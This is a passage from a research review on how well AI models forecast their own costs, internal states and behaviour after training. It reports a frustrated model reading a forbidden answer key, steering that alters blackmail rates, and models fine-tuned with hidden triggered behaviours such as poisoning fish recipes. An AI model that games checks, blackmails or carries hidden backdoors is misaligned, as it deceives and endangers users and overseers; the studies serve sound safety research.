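Users of agents usually pay by the token, so forecasting token use helps predict what a task will cost. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, asked eight models to predict their token use on the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues. The agents could inspect the code and run preliminary commands before answering. Their forecasts correlated with actual use at 0.39 at most, and every model underestimated its token use.

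This looks inconsistent with the overestimates of time, but the two need not conflict. Most of the tokens are input. At every step, an agent rereads everything that has accumulated in its context, which costs money but, because software can reuse earlier processing, need not add much time. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. Over 50 steps the agent reads

$$2{,}000\times(1+2+\dots+50)=2.55\text{ million tokens}.$$

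An agent that expected to need 25 steps would predict 0.65 million tokens. It would forecast half the true number of steps but only a quarter of the true number of tokens. An agent that expects too few steps but allows too much time for each could therefore overestimate how long the task will take and underestimate what it will cost. No study has tested this by collecting forecasts of both duration and cost from the same runs.

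Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens to predict a task's cost as to do the task. Sonnet 4.5 used about a third as many tokens for the prediction as for the task, and GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many.

*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared self-forecasts of token use with forecasts from a statistical program trained on records of earlier runs. Before GPT-5.4 started on a software issue, its forecasts were off by 152,000 tokens on average, close to the program's 144,000. Once work was under way, the program's forecasts improved much more with the new information. They were off by 80,000 for the remaining tokens, compared with 126,000 for the model's.

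GPT-5.4's estimates were also overconfident. For a set of tasks they ran repeatedly, the researchers asked for ranges that should contain the true total 90% of the time. The ranges GPT-5.4 gave before starting contained the total 52.7% of the time, and the program's ranges did so 82.0% of the time. A user who budgeted for the top of the model's range would run out of money much more often than the stated 90% implies.

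## Predicting internal states

An internal state is harder to check than success on a task. If a chatbot predicts that an hour of insults will leave it distressed, asking it afterwards whether it is distressed only produces another self-report.

### What a test would need

Testing whether a model can forecast its own states requires a prediction made before an event, a state that follows the event, and a measure of that state that doesn't depend on the model's own report, such as a probe reading or a change in behaviour. Studies of how well people predict their feelings mostly rely on self-ratings instead of an independent measure. People's reports of their mood are known to have at least some connection with their mood, but it is uncertain whether language models' reports are connected with their states.

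A brief search found no study that meets all three conditions, though one may exist. Research so far has mostly tested the tools for measuring internal states, and forecasts of those states can't be scored until the tools work.

The nearest case has predictions but no outcomes. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Nobody measured any state afterwards, so the ratings could not turn out right or wrong. But they depended heavily on how the researchers asked for them. The researchers fitted curves in which the strength of the predicted feeling depends on the sum $x$:

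$$\text{rating}=\beta x^{\rho}.$$

When two of the models rated each sum in a separate conversation, $\rho$ was between about 0.16 and 0.20. At 0.20, winning £10 gets a rating 1.6 times as high as winning £1. When the same models rated all the sums in one list, $\rho$ was between 0.87 and 0.98. At 0.98, winning £10 gets a rating 9.5 times as high as winning £1. Anyone scoring such forecasts would first have to decide which set of ratings to treat as the model's forecast.

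In separate conversations, most of the models also expected gains to feel stronger than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 or more at about +50 and losses of the same size at about −26, whereas people doing a similar task rate the two as about equally strong. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, a 2026 comparison of successive OpenAI models, similarly found a higher baseline in their happiness ratings than in people's. A model's ratings may therefore start from a positive baseline, whatever happens to it.

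### Reporting a state that researchers created

Reporting a present state should be easier than forecasting a later one, but normally nobody knows what the correct report would be. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic avoided this problem by creating the state artificially. Lindsey obtained a pattern for "all caps", for example, by recording a model's activations on a text in capital letters and subtracting its activations on a control text. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts", added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed one.

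Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named an injected concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the layer and injection strength that worked best. Other models did so less often.

Several controls show that the model was not just guessing. In some trials, Lindsey injected nothing, to check whether the model would report an injection anyway. In the successful trials, the model reported an injection before the pattern had affected its text, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. The form of the question also matters. If someone injects "love" and asks what the model is thinking about, it may answer "love" only because that has become the most likely way to finish the sentence. Saying whether it notices anything unusual requires a further step, because the word "yes" is unrelated to love.

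Lindsey counts a report as introspective if it is accurate, would have differed had the state differed, does not depend on the model reading its own output, and comes from an internal representation of the state. The experiments mainly test the first three criteria and give only indirect evidence for the fourth. Even in successful trials, the model may invent much of its reply. For example, Opus 4.1 described the injected pattern as "overly intense", which the experiment could not confirm.

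Self-report misses about four out of five injected concepts under favourable conditions. If naturally occurring states are as hard to report, a perfectly accurate forecast would look wrong most of the time when scored against the model's own later report. But naturally occurring states may be easier to report, since an injected pattern is unlike anything that occurs in ordinary use.

Another of the experiments could test forecasts of internal states if it included a prediction step. Lindsey told models to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums", then measured how strongly the word's pattern appeared in their activations. The pattern was stronger when models were told to think about the word, but it stayed above its usual level even when they were told not to. A researcher could ask a separate copy of the model beforehand how well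 it would follow each instruction, then check its answer against the activations without asking the model anything afterwards. A model that predicted it could keep aquariums entirely out of its activations would be wrong.

### How the question changes the reading

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested whether models' ratings of moods and similar states match probe readings. They generated 100 conversations for each of eight models with 1 billion to 27 billion weights. In each conversation, another model played the user for ten turns.

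The researchers trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. For the wellbeing probe, for example, they told a model to act happy or sad and compared its activations. They checked the probes by steering the model along them and showing pairs of its replies to a separate model, which could usually tell which reply the researchers had steered towards the happier or more interested end (median accuracy 82%).

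After every turn, the researchers asked each model to rate its state from 0 to 9. They took one probe reading over the reply that preceded the question and another at the point where the model began to answer. Eight models and four states gave 32 model-state pairs to compare.

| | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which ratings rose significantly with the probe score | 13 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
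| Share of rating variance that the probe explained in those pairs | 2.0% | 13.6% |

These percentages correspond to correlations of roughly 0.14 and 0.37. Both overstate how well the ratings match the probe scores, because they leave out the pairs with no clear association. On average, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose over a conversation while the probe scores fell.

The question also shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the score at the start of the model's next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the previous reply, which mentions no feelings, shifted it just as much. A question may change the model's condition, or activations may just look different when a model is about to write a number. Either way, a reading taken at that point is weak evidence of the model's state before the question.

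A before-and-after comparison would avoid the problem only if every question moved the score by the same amount. Suppose researchers ask a model how happy it is, insult it for an hour and ask again. If both questions moved the score by the same 3.1 standard deviations, subtracting one reading from the other would cancel the shift.

Besides adding a constant to the probe scores, the rating question removes most of the differences between conversations, which are what a forecast has to predict. Without a rating question, scores at the start of consecutive replies had a median correlation of 0.50. The score after the question had a correlation of only 0.12 with the score at the start of the next ordinary reply. Subtracting one post-question score from another may therefore leave mainly the effects of the two questions.

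A request for a forecast could disturb the state in the same way, and it may affect everything that follows if it stays in the conversation. Researchers can avoid this more easily with language models than with people. They can copy a conversation, ask one copy for a forecast, and run the other through the insults without questions while a probe records its activations. Martorell and Bianchi did something similar by removing each rating question before the conversation continued.

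Copying does not settle what a rating measures. Steering along a probe moved the corresponding rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 pairs, so the ratings do depend on that information. However, a rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 pairs. In one Llama model, the wellbeing rating followed the interest probe (0.77) much more closely than the wellbeing probe (0.10). The ratings also changed little when the researchers asked about the user's state instead of the model's. Larger models did no better, but the largest had only 27 billion weights, so the result may not hold for today's leading models.

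### Choices as a measure of wellbeing

Researchers can ask a model to choose instead of asking it for a number. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues measured what they call functional wellbeing in several ways, without claiming that the models are conscious. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes the methods in detail.

| Measure | What the model reads | What it answers |
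|---|---|---|
| Choice about hypothetical outcomes | Descriptions of two states of the world | Which it prefers |
| Choice about completed conversations | Two transcripts, laid out as if it had been the assistant | Which made it "more happy / less sad" |
| Self-rating | One such transcript | How happy it felt overall, from 1 to 7 |

The researchers turned many such choices into scores. They gave each option $i$ an average value $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$, because a model does not always choose consistently. In a model of this kind, the chance of choosing A over B is

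$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A averages 1, B averages 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model picks A about 76% of the time.

In the published results, conversations where users reflect on something good in their lives scored highest, at +2.30. Attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules scored lowest, at −1.63, below conversations with a user in crisis.

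Across 42 models, the average correlation between self-ratings and choices about completed conversations was 0.47. The two measures are clearly related, but they share only about a fifth of their variance, even though both concern happiness after the same kind of transcript. Ren and colleagues also report that all their measures, including those based on hypothetical choices, agree more closely as models get larger, but this trend alone doesn't show how accurately hypothetical choices would predict later ones.

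They also trained probes on twelve models, using activations from the end of a transcript, before any question about happiness. The probes predicted the models' choices with 82.9% accuracy, close to the 84.6% that the fitted scores achieved. This seems to conflict with Martorell and Bianchi's finding of almost no connection between ratings and the state before the question, but the two studies trained their probes differently. Ren's probes learned to predict the choices themselves, so they could use anything in the activations that helped, including the topic. For example, a probe that detects an attempted trick can predict that the model will call it unpleasant. Martorell and Bianchi's probes learned the difference between acting happy and acting sad, which more directly tests whether a rating reflects a mood.

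#### Are the hypothetical choices forecasts?

The hypothetical choices, as collected, are not forecasts of the choices about completed conversations, mainly because the two sets concern different events. A model that prefers a cure for cancer to some other outcome never goes through either. A preference is also not a prediction about happiness, since someone may choose to visit a dying friend instead of going to a party without expecting to enjoy the visit more.

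Researchers could turn the comparison into a forecast by describing two conversations, asking the model which would leave it happier, running fresh copies through both, and then showing the model the two transcripts and asking again. The use of transcripts matters less than it might seem, since a chatbot always rereads its conversation as text. However, the outcome would still be something the model says. If its answers are consistent, it may only be applying the same opinion of insults twice, in which case it would have predicted its reply well without providing evidence about its state.

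Behaviour would be a better outcome for testing predictions of internal states. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared models' stated preferences with their behaviour in a virtual environment. The preferences often predicted the behaviour, more consistently in some models and conditions than in others. Ren and colleagues gave models a tool for ending a conversation. Models tended to use it more in conversations with low scores, though the relationship was much stronger in some models than in others.

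### A measure that leaves out the words

Berg and Kaiser (2026) come closer to an independent measure in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. *Valence* is the positive or negative quality of a state, such as its pleasantness or unpleasantness. In their experiments, a model "visits" two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each. On each visit, it writes a few sentences about its present experience. It then chooses which zone to continue in.

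In the first version, the researchers steered the model towards a positive or negative state whenever it was in one of the zones. The model was more likely to choose that zone after positive steering. But steering had also made the model's sentences about the zone more cheerful, so it might just have been choosing the zone with the nicer description.

In the second version, the model therefore wrote all its sentences without steering. The researchers then ran the finished text through the model again, steering it only while it processed the passages about one zone, and switched the steering off before the choice. The conditions used identical text and differed only in the results of the model's earlier computation, which software stores for reuse.

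The hidden difference still affected the choice, and stronger steering had a larger effect. Steering in random directions had much smaller effects that averaged about zero. The result was robust in five of the seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B.

This design provides a later state and a way to measure it that does not depend on the model's description. However, the state may not be the model's own. The effect was about the same size when the passages described someone else's visit, and the steering also changed the model's predictions of what a third person, who had never visited either zone, would choose. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model seems to store the difference as a property of the zone rather than as a record of how it felt there. A person might similarly come to think of a restaurant as good without remembering enjoying a meal there.

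The researchers also let one model, OLMo-2-32B, control its own steering. They told it that they had made an "adjustment", without saying what this did, and let it write with the adjustment in place. The model did not tend to bring back positive steering, but it regularly removed negative steering, more often than it removed random patterns. This looks like escape from a bad state, but the model could read what it had just written and may have rejected the adjustment because the text was gloomy.

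### The dispute over functional states

In October 2026, Williams argued that studies of this kind had not yet shown that models have states that work like pleasure and displeasure. Williams left consciousness aside and considered only whether the states have the right causes and effects. The argument covers Ren's study and two others. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found patterns for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Han and colleagues found a pattern in a small Qwen model that tracked how well the model was doing at its task.

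Williams accepts that these studies found internal states that can be positive or negative, vary in strength and respond systematically to events. But a preference, a judgement that something is good, or a representation of somebody else's feelings would also have these properties. For example, a chess player can follow who is winning without feeling much about it.

Pleasure and pain also motivate people to prolong what feels good and stop what feels bad, and sometimes to act on the feeling itself, as when they take a painkiller. Ren and colleagues tested part of this by giving models a tool to end conversations, though they offered no matching way to prolong good ones. But a model may end a conversation because training taught it that the topic is inappropriate, and the same training could lead it to call that conversation unpleasant. In Sofroniew's study, steering towards either happiness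 or sadness made blackmail less likely, so whether the emotion was positive or negative did not explain that behaviour.

Williams finds stronger evidence in work by Gilg and colleagues on choices between future tasks. Steering Gemma 3 27B along a preference pattern could make it choose a task it would otherwise have ranked lower, though the researchers found no such effect in a larger Qwen model. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes a probe that reads Gemma's activations when it has seen a single task. The probe's output correlated at 0.86 with scores from the model's choices between pairs of tasks. However, a preference can guide a choice without being pleasant or unpleasant.

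The most important objection for forecasting is that a probe may detect someone else's state instead of the model's. The patterns in Claude for fear, joy and other emotions were the same whether the emotion belonged to the assistant, the user or a character in a story. If a model spends an hour with a frightened user, a fear probe may score highly because the user is afraid. A forecast that the conversation would leave the model calm would then be marked wrong because of the user's fear. Berg and Kaiser's experiment is ambiguous in a similar way, since the steering also affected predictions about other people.

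Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, argue that researchers can study such states without first settling what they are. For them, a model's functional welfare consists of the welfare-like behaviours and dispositions that vary with its sense of how well it is doing at its goals. They propose three tests for claiming that a model has such a state:

- Several different measures should agree.
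- The state should predict behaviour outside the situation that caused it.
- If fine-tuning is supposed to have changed the state, the new model should still differ from the original when both get the same conversation history.

Jhaveri and colleagues also ran these tests on Gemma 3 27B without steering, by repeatedly rejecting its answers. Several indicators of frustration rose, and the model became more likely to break rules. It read a forbidden answer key 38 percentage points more often. A model whose answers keep failing has an obvious reason to look at the key, so this result could occur without frustration. The third test helps separate the two explanations, because a model fine-tuned on its own narrated solutions broke fewer rules after the same rejections. However, fine-tuning could also have made it more obedient in general, and the researchers call their results preliminary.

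Williams asks whether a state works like pleasure or pain, while Jhaveri and colleagues ask whether it helps predict what a model will do, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to. A state could meet the second standard without meeting the first, and the second may be enough for a forecast. Researchers could ask a fresh copy of Gemma how often it would read the answer key after ten rejections and after none, then count how often other copies do so in each case. Comparing the forecasts with the counts would test whether the model can foresee an effect of repeated rejection, even if "frustration" is the wrong name for the cause.

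## How training affects self-prediction

Most of the models discussed so far were not trained to forecast their own behaviour, which might partly explain their poor results. Researchers can provide this training by measuring what a model does and fine-tuning it to predict the measurements. But fine-tuning can also change the behaviour that the model is learning to predict.

### The fixed-point problem

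Suppose a model gives in to users in 40% of disputes, and researchers fine-tune it to answer "40%" when asked how often it does this. The model learns the answer, but the training also lowers the actual rate to 30%. Its forecast is now 10 points too high, though 40% was correct before training.

The researchers could go back to the original model and train it to say "30%" instead. This may not work either, because teaching it a different number may lead to different behaviour. Suppose that teaching the original model a rate of $r$ per cent always gives it an actual rate of

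$$b = 20 + 0.25\,r.$$

| Round | Rate taught (%) | Actual rate after training (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 27.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 27.5 | 26.9 | 0.6 |

The rates approach 26.7%, the only rate that remains accurate after the model is trained on it. This is a *fixed point*, a value that a function returns unchanged. The errors shrink because the actual rate changes by only a quarter as much as the taught rate. If it changed by more than the taught rate, the errors would grow with each round. If training shifted behaviour to 30% whatever rate was taught, the rate taught in the second round would be exactly right.

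Researchers have to measure the trained model's behaviour again. If they score its predictions against the record it learned from, they will miss the problem, because the model in round 1 would get a perfect score.

People's predictions can also change what they do, as perhaps happened with the employees who chose fruit a week ahead. But a fine-tuned model's behaviour can change even when the forecast isn't in its context, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

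Training a model to talk about itself can also change how it behaves on other tasks. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, fine-tuned models on a few hundred reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Some models were trained on the reactions of a person who feels incapable, and others on those of a person who feels capable. The "incapable" models were about three to six times as likely as the others to answer "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer correctly. The training also shifted the models' choices on a questionnaire. Emotionally neutral reactions to the same events didn't produce the same shift, so it came from the content of the reactions and not just from fine-tuning. These models learned beliefs instead of forecasts, so the experiment doesn't show that teaching a model to predict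 it will give in 40% of the time would change how often it does.

### Training on a behavioural record

Blandfort and Pawar asked four models yes-or-no questions about traits and behaviours in 151 categories. Answering "yes" showed the trait in some questions, and answering "no" showed it in others. For each category, they measured how much more often a model showed the trait when that required a "yes" than when it required a "no". For example, a model that showed the trait 70% of the time when the answer was "yes" and 50% when it was "no" would have a gap of 20 points. These gaps hardly correlate between models, so knowing how AI systems generally behave is little help in predicting a particular model's gaps.

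Each training example showed a model several questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 like them it would answer with "yes". The correct answer was the model's own measured rate. The researchers then compared the forecast gaps with the measured gaps in 40 categories left out of training.

| Model | Correlation with own behaviour before training | After training, with new behaviour | After training, with old behaviour | Change in the gap (points) |
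|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 |

All four models improved. Gemma and DeepSeek hardly changed their behaviour, so their scores were almost the same whether the researchers compared their forecasts with the old behaviour or the new. Qwen changed more, and its forecasts matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, as in the numerical example.

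Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama, the model that changed most, also partly describes its old behaviour. But in their published numbers, Llama's forecasts fit its new behaviour much better than its old. Either the two numbers are in the wrong columns or Llama does not show the problem in this form.

The correlations cannot show where the improvement came from, since a different model trained on the same records might have improved as much. They also don't show whether the models' behaviour changed because of the numbers they learned or because any fine-tuning would have changed it. Training a model on another model's rates would help separate these explanations.

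#### What did not transfer

The researchers also tested the trained models on some of their nine original behaviours. The correlation for Gemma's forecasts of where it favours some demographic groups rose by 0.41. The correlation for the cross-model mean, which uses no answers from Gemma, also rose by 0.12. Training had made Gemma behave more like other models, so any reasonable forecast of it would have improved. Subtracting the 0.12 leaves a gain of 0.29 for Gemma, and the same calculation gives 0.07 to 0.14 for the other three models.

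Training did not consistently improve forecasts of exam accuracy or of giving in to users. Before training, Llama always predicted that it would never give in. After training, its forecasts varied by subject, but their correlation with its behaviour was −0.24. The researchers also trained a separate copy to predict how far its rates differed from those of a typical model, and that copy reached +0.33. Such different results for the same model and behaviour suggest that neither is very reliable. Forecasts based on the exact questions, which had been among the better self-forecasts, did not consistently improve either.

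A third kind of training repeated Binder and colleagues' method, with 30,000 examples in which the model predicts a property of its next reply.

| Model | Accuracy on single replies, before and after | Correlation for rates from a description, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% → 74% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34% → 70% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% → 65% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
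| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62% → 71% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

Always guessing the most common property would have been right about 38% to 43% of the time, so the models did learn to predict single replies. The same training made them almost no better at predicting their general tendencies, which is stronger evidence that the two skills are separate than a comparison of different models on different tests would be.

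This result is one reason Blandfort and Pawar suspect that a model's activations contain its next reply but not its rates. If they are right, training can teach a model to report information it already computes, but for rates it can only teach facts about particular kinds of question. They suggest testing this by training a probe to read a model's rates from its activations. If the probe succeeded, it would show that the activations contain the rates and the model is just failing to report them.

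### Limiting the change in behaviour

A developer could try to avoid the fixed-point problem by penalising changes in behaviour during training. *Introspective Coupling* describes an experiment of this kind, in which Qwen3-8B learned to predict how its answer would change if the researchers removed a cue from the prompt, such as a hint that the answer to an exam question is A. The researchers took the correct predictions from the model's behaviour before training, and penalised the model whenever its ordinary answers moved away from the original ones.

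With the penalty, the model's behaviour on the exam questions still matched the original in about 86% of cases during training, compared with 54% without it. Where the old and new behaviour called for different predictions, the model trained with the penalty predicted its new behaviour in 79% of cases for exam questions, 82% for judgements of personal disputes and 63% for refusals, although every training example had described its old behaviour. Without the penalty, the predictions fitted the old behaviour better.

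A model trained on a slightly outdated record of its behaviour can still predict its current behaviour, because it may learn to work out its current answer instead of memorising the old one. In one test, researchers trained Qwen on predictions that described a Llama model, which were correct for Qwen only 53% of the time. Qwen still predicted itself better than it predicted Llama, but its accuracy on itself was 69%, compared with 88% after training on its own record. In another test, they taught the model answers to nonsense questions but no predictions about those answers, and it correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint from those questions 90.5% of the time.

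These results concern single replies, and each model practised only one kind of task. The researchers think the training examples have to stay close to the model's current behaviour (roughly 70% agreement), but their tests of different learning rates (how much each training step changes the weights) gave some evidence against this. Nobody has shown that the same penalty would work for forecasts of rates.

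### Predicting the effect of prompt edits

*Would this change your answer?* describes training on a much wider range of edits than planting hints in exam questions. One such edit is renaming the variables in a piece of code. Each training example presented a claim that an edit would change how often the model did something by at least 30 percentage points, and the model had to answer yes or no. The researchers had already made the edits and measured the effects. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they left out cases in between.

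Qwen3-8B was trained on about 37,000 such examples, half of them true, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. The researchers then tested the models on a task the training had not targeted, predicting the effect of removing a hint. Half of the hints had changed the model's answer. The accuracies below are calculated from the published rates of correct and false "yes" answers.

| Model | What the researchers removed | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 as an outsider |
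|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion on a personal dispute | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | Hint in an exam question | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion on a personal dispute | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Hint in an exam question | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Before training, the small model nearly always predicted that removing the hint would change its answer, and the large one rarely did. Training improved both models' predictions, but the large model still predicted a change too rarely. It identified only 45% of the exam hints that had changed its answer, with a false alarm rate of 1%. A lower threshold for predicting a change would probably have raised its accuracy.

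Training also helped on new edits to ordinary conversations and to conversations from a different source, an automated tool that tries to provoke bad behaviour. On these sets, the trained models' AUROC came within 0.03 of Opus's. Opus had no training on the target's behaviour and was given only the conversation and the proposed edit.

The training does transfer, but this does not seem to depend on self-knowledge, since a second model trained on the same examples did just as well. The models probably learned which kinds of edit tend to matter. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers used a penalty to keep Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. Its predictions did not improve, so outdated training examples were probably not limiting them.

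Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. Other models then used these explanations to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weaker models, but they often contained confident, specific claims that were wrong, which misled stronger models.

### Reports of trained-in behaviour

A model can sometimes describe a behaviour it has learned, even if it was never trained to describe itself. According to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that models fine-tuned on examples of a behaviour could describe it, although the examples never did. Wang and colleagues later found that this ability is severely limited when the behaviour appears only under narrow conditions.

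*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors* studies versions of Qwen3-14B that each had one hidden behaviour, plus a control version that had none. One version replied in French whenever a rare marker appeared in the prompt. Another added a poisonous ingredient to recipes, but only to those for fish.

To get a model to report its behaviour, the researchers first compared its activations on its fine-tuning data with those on ordinary text. The difference gave them a pattern associated with the behaviour. They then trained an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights, that keeps this pattern active while the model answers general questions about itself. The training also stopped the model from acting out the behaviour, such as speaking French, when it answered these questions.

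The method produced some correct reports for each of the seven hidden behaviours. An earlier method, which trains one adapter on many models and applies it to new ones, had results ranging from near-perfect to complete failure. Where it failed, more than 95% of its reports were false. The new method roughly halved the rate of false reports but didn't eliminate them. Many of its questions are also worded as if there is something unusual to report, so an auditor would still need to test the model's answers.

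These reports describe a present disposition instead of forecasting an act. "I switch to French" gives no estimate of how often the model will do so in the next 100 prompts with the marker. The researchers scored whether the description matched the behaviour they had implanted. An auditor could get a self-forecast by asking the model how often it will switch under a stated condition, then counting how often it does.

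The adapter may also offer a way around the fixed-point problem. The original weights stay frozen, so a developer can attach the adapter for questioning and remove it before using the model. A developer could also deploy the unmodified Qwen2.5 72B and question the trained copy about it, since the copy's forecasts correlated at 0.95 with the original's behaviour. The forecaster would not be quite the same system as the one it describes, but this may not matter in practice.

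### Foreseeing the effects of training

So far, the models have forecast or described their current behaviour. Self-simulation helps less in predicting the effect of future training, because that training will change the weights.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested this with fine-tuning data that might make a model misbehave. A narrow flaw in the data can have broad effects. For example, a model trained on flattering business advice might also become more deceptive. The researchers fine-tuned 17 models on a total of 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of misbehaviour before and after. Forecasters estimated the probability that a particular kind of misbehaviour would increase both by a statistically significant amount and by more than it normally would after training on harmless data.

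Each forecaster saw a definition of the misbehaviour with ten sample questions, a description of the model including its current rate of misbehaviour, and the rule for counting an increase. Most also saw 100 of the 1,000 or so training examples. The final test had 426 cases, all involving five of the stronger models and datasets that the researchers had held back. Misbehaviour increased in 95 of them.

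| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model itself | 0.448 |
| 17 leading models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.682 |
| How often this kind of misbehaviour increased in other training runs | 0.713 |
| Three leading models, also shown how weaker models changed after the same training | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| A statistical model that combined four measurements | 0.801 |

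The target models' forecasts contained no useful information about which cases would go wrong. They scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing, but with only 95 increases, random forecasts could easily produce that score.

This does not establish that the models lack insight into themselves. As Chen and colleagues point out, the target models were weaker than the outside forecasters, so they may just be worse at forecasting. The targets also received the same prompt as the outside forecasters, so they may have had little reason to treat the question as being about themselves. A better test would have each of the five target models forecast both itself and the other four.

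The best forecaster was a statistical model that used almost no information about the target model. One AI system read the training data and wrote a report on the data's flaws, and a second used the report to score how strongly the data encouraged the misbehaviour in question and misbehaviour in general. The statistical model combined these two scores with how often that misbehaviour had increased in other training runs and how often the target already showed it. Only the last input depends on the target, and removing it lowered the AUROC by just 0.015.

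Self-knowledge may still improve a model's forecasts. In an analysis of the training cases, differences between models accounted for about 19% of the variation in outcomes. Another 40% came from particular combinations of model and dataset, or from noise. If a model could tell how it would react to a particular dataset, its forecast could capture some of this variation.

The language model GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four measurements, ranked the cases by risk almost as well as the statistical model, with an AUROC of 0.785. But its probabilities were badly off. Its Brier score was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the statistical model. That is worse than the score of about 0.17 it would have got by giving every case a 22% chance, the actual share of increases.

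These results all come from fairly small fine-tuning runs and multiple-choice answers, which may not match how a model behaves in conversation. The effects of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, could be easier or harder to forecast.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) covers a related task, in which language models predict how other models' *loss*, a measure of prediction error, will change during training. In one set of fine-tuning runs, Claude Opus 5 was given only the loss so far and predicted a remaining fall about two thirds as large as the actual one. When the prompt also gave details such as how many times the training would repeat the same data, it predicted 2.7 times the actual fall. Most of its explanations mentioned memorisation or overfitting, which are real effects of repeating data, but it greatly overestimated how much repetition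 would lower the loss.

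## Whether the human biases explain the errors of AI systems

AI systems make some of the same mistakes about themselves as people do. They predict that they will behave better than they do, and they are too confident that they will finish a task. But the same mistake can have different causes in people and in AI systems, so a correction that works for one may not work for the other. A human bias explains a model's error only if the model has something like the process behind that bias, and if changing that process changes the error.

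Patterns of overconfidence in people and AI systems may match less closely than an average suggests. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared how confident people and five language models were in their answers to reasoning problems. All five models overestimated their chance of being right, by between 20% and 60%. People were about as accurate as the more advanced models but much less overconfident. When they were certain of an answer, people and models were similarly biased, but as certainty fell, the models' bias grew much faster than people's. A theory of human overconfidence would have to explain this difference before anyone could apply it to models.

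To test the three human biases on AI systems, researchers would have to turn each into a claim that could be false.

| Human bias | Claim about a model | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Focalism | It leaves out steps and competing demands that it could have listed | Listing them does not improve its forecasts of long tasks |
| Immune neglect | It does not foresee how later reasoning or self-justification will change its answer | Its forecasts are as accurate when such a process intervenes as when none does |
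| Projection bias | Its forecasts for another context lean towards its behaviour in the present one | Its forecasts for that context are the same wherever it makes them |

### Focalism and overlooked steps

Focalism could explain an agent's overconfidence if the agent can list what a task involves but leaves most of it out of its forecast. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. Its chance of success is $0.98^{50}$, or 36%. If it considers only the ten most obvious steps, it will predict $0.98^{10}$, or 82%. It may also overlook competing demands, as the football fans overlooked lectures and lunch. For an agent, these might be a style guide it has to follow or other jobs that use up its budget.

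The closest evidence comes from time estimates, and most of it counts against the idea that AI systems err because they forget steps. A forecaster who forgets steps should underestimate how long a task will take, as the thesis students did. GPT-5 typically expected short tasks to take about six times as long as they did, so thinking of more steps would probably make its estimates worse. Garikaparthi also asked models how long a task had taken after they finished it, when there were no steps left to overlook. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8 seconds. After longer jobs as an agent, it estimated 30 seconds for work that had taken 10 minutes. A model that does not know its own speed could make both the overestimate and the underestimate.

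Agents also overestimate their chance of success and underestimate their token use. These errors are more plausible examples of focalism, because overlooking steps would cause both. But an agent might also be overconfident because it doesn't know what the tests of its code will check. And in Barkan and colleagues' tests on software issues, reasoning models did no better than other models, even though they can write out the steps before they forecast.

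A search for studies in which models listed the steps before forecasting found none, though some may exist. An experiment could collect four forecasts for each task:

- one from the task description alone;
- one after the model lists the steps and competing demands;
- one after the model writes something equally long about the task, such as a summary of its background;
- one after the model reads a list of steps taken from real attempts.

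If focalism explains the errors, the model's own list should help more than the summary. If only the list from real attempts helps, the model lacked information rather than overlooking information it had.

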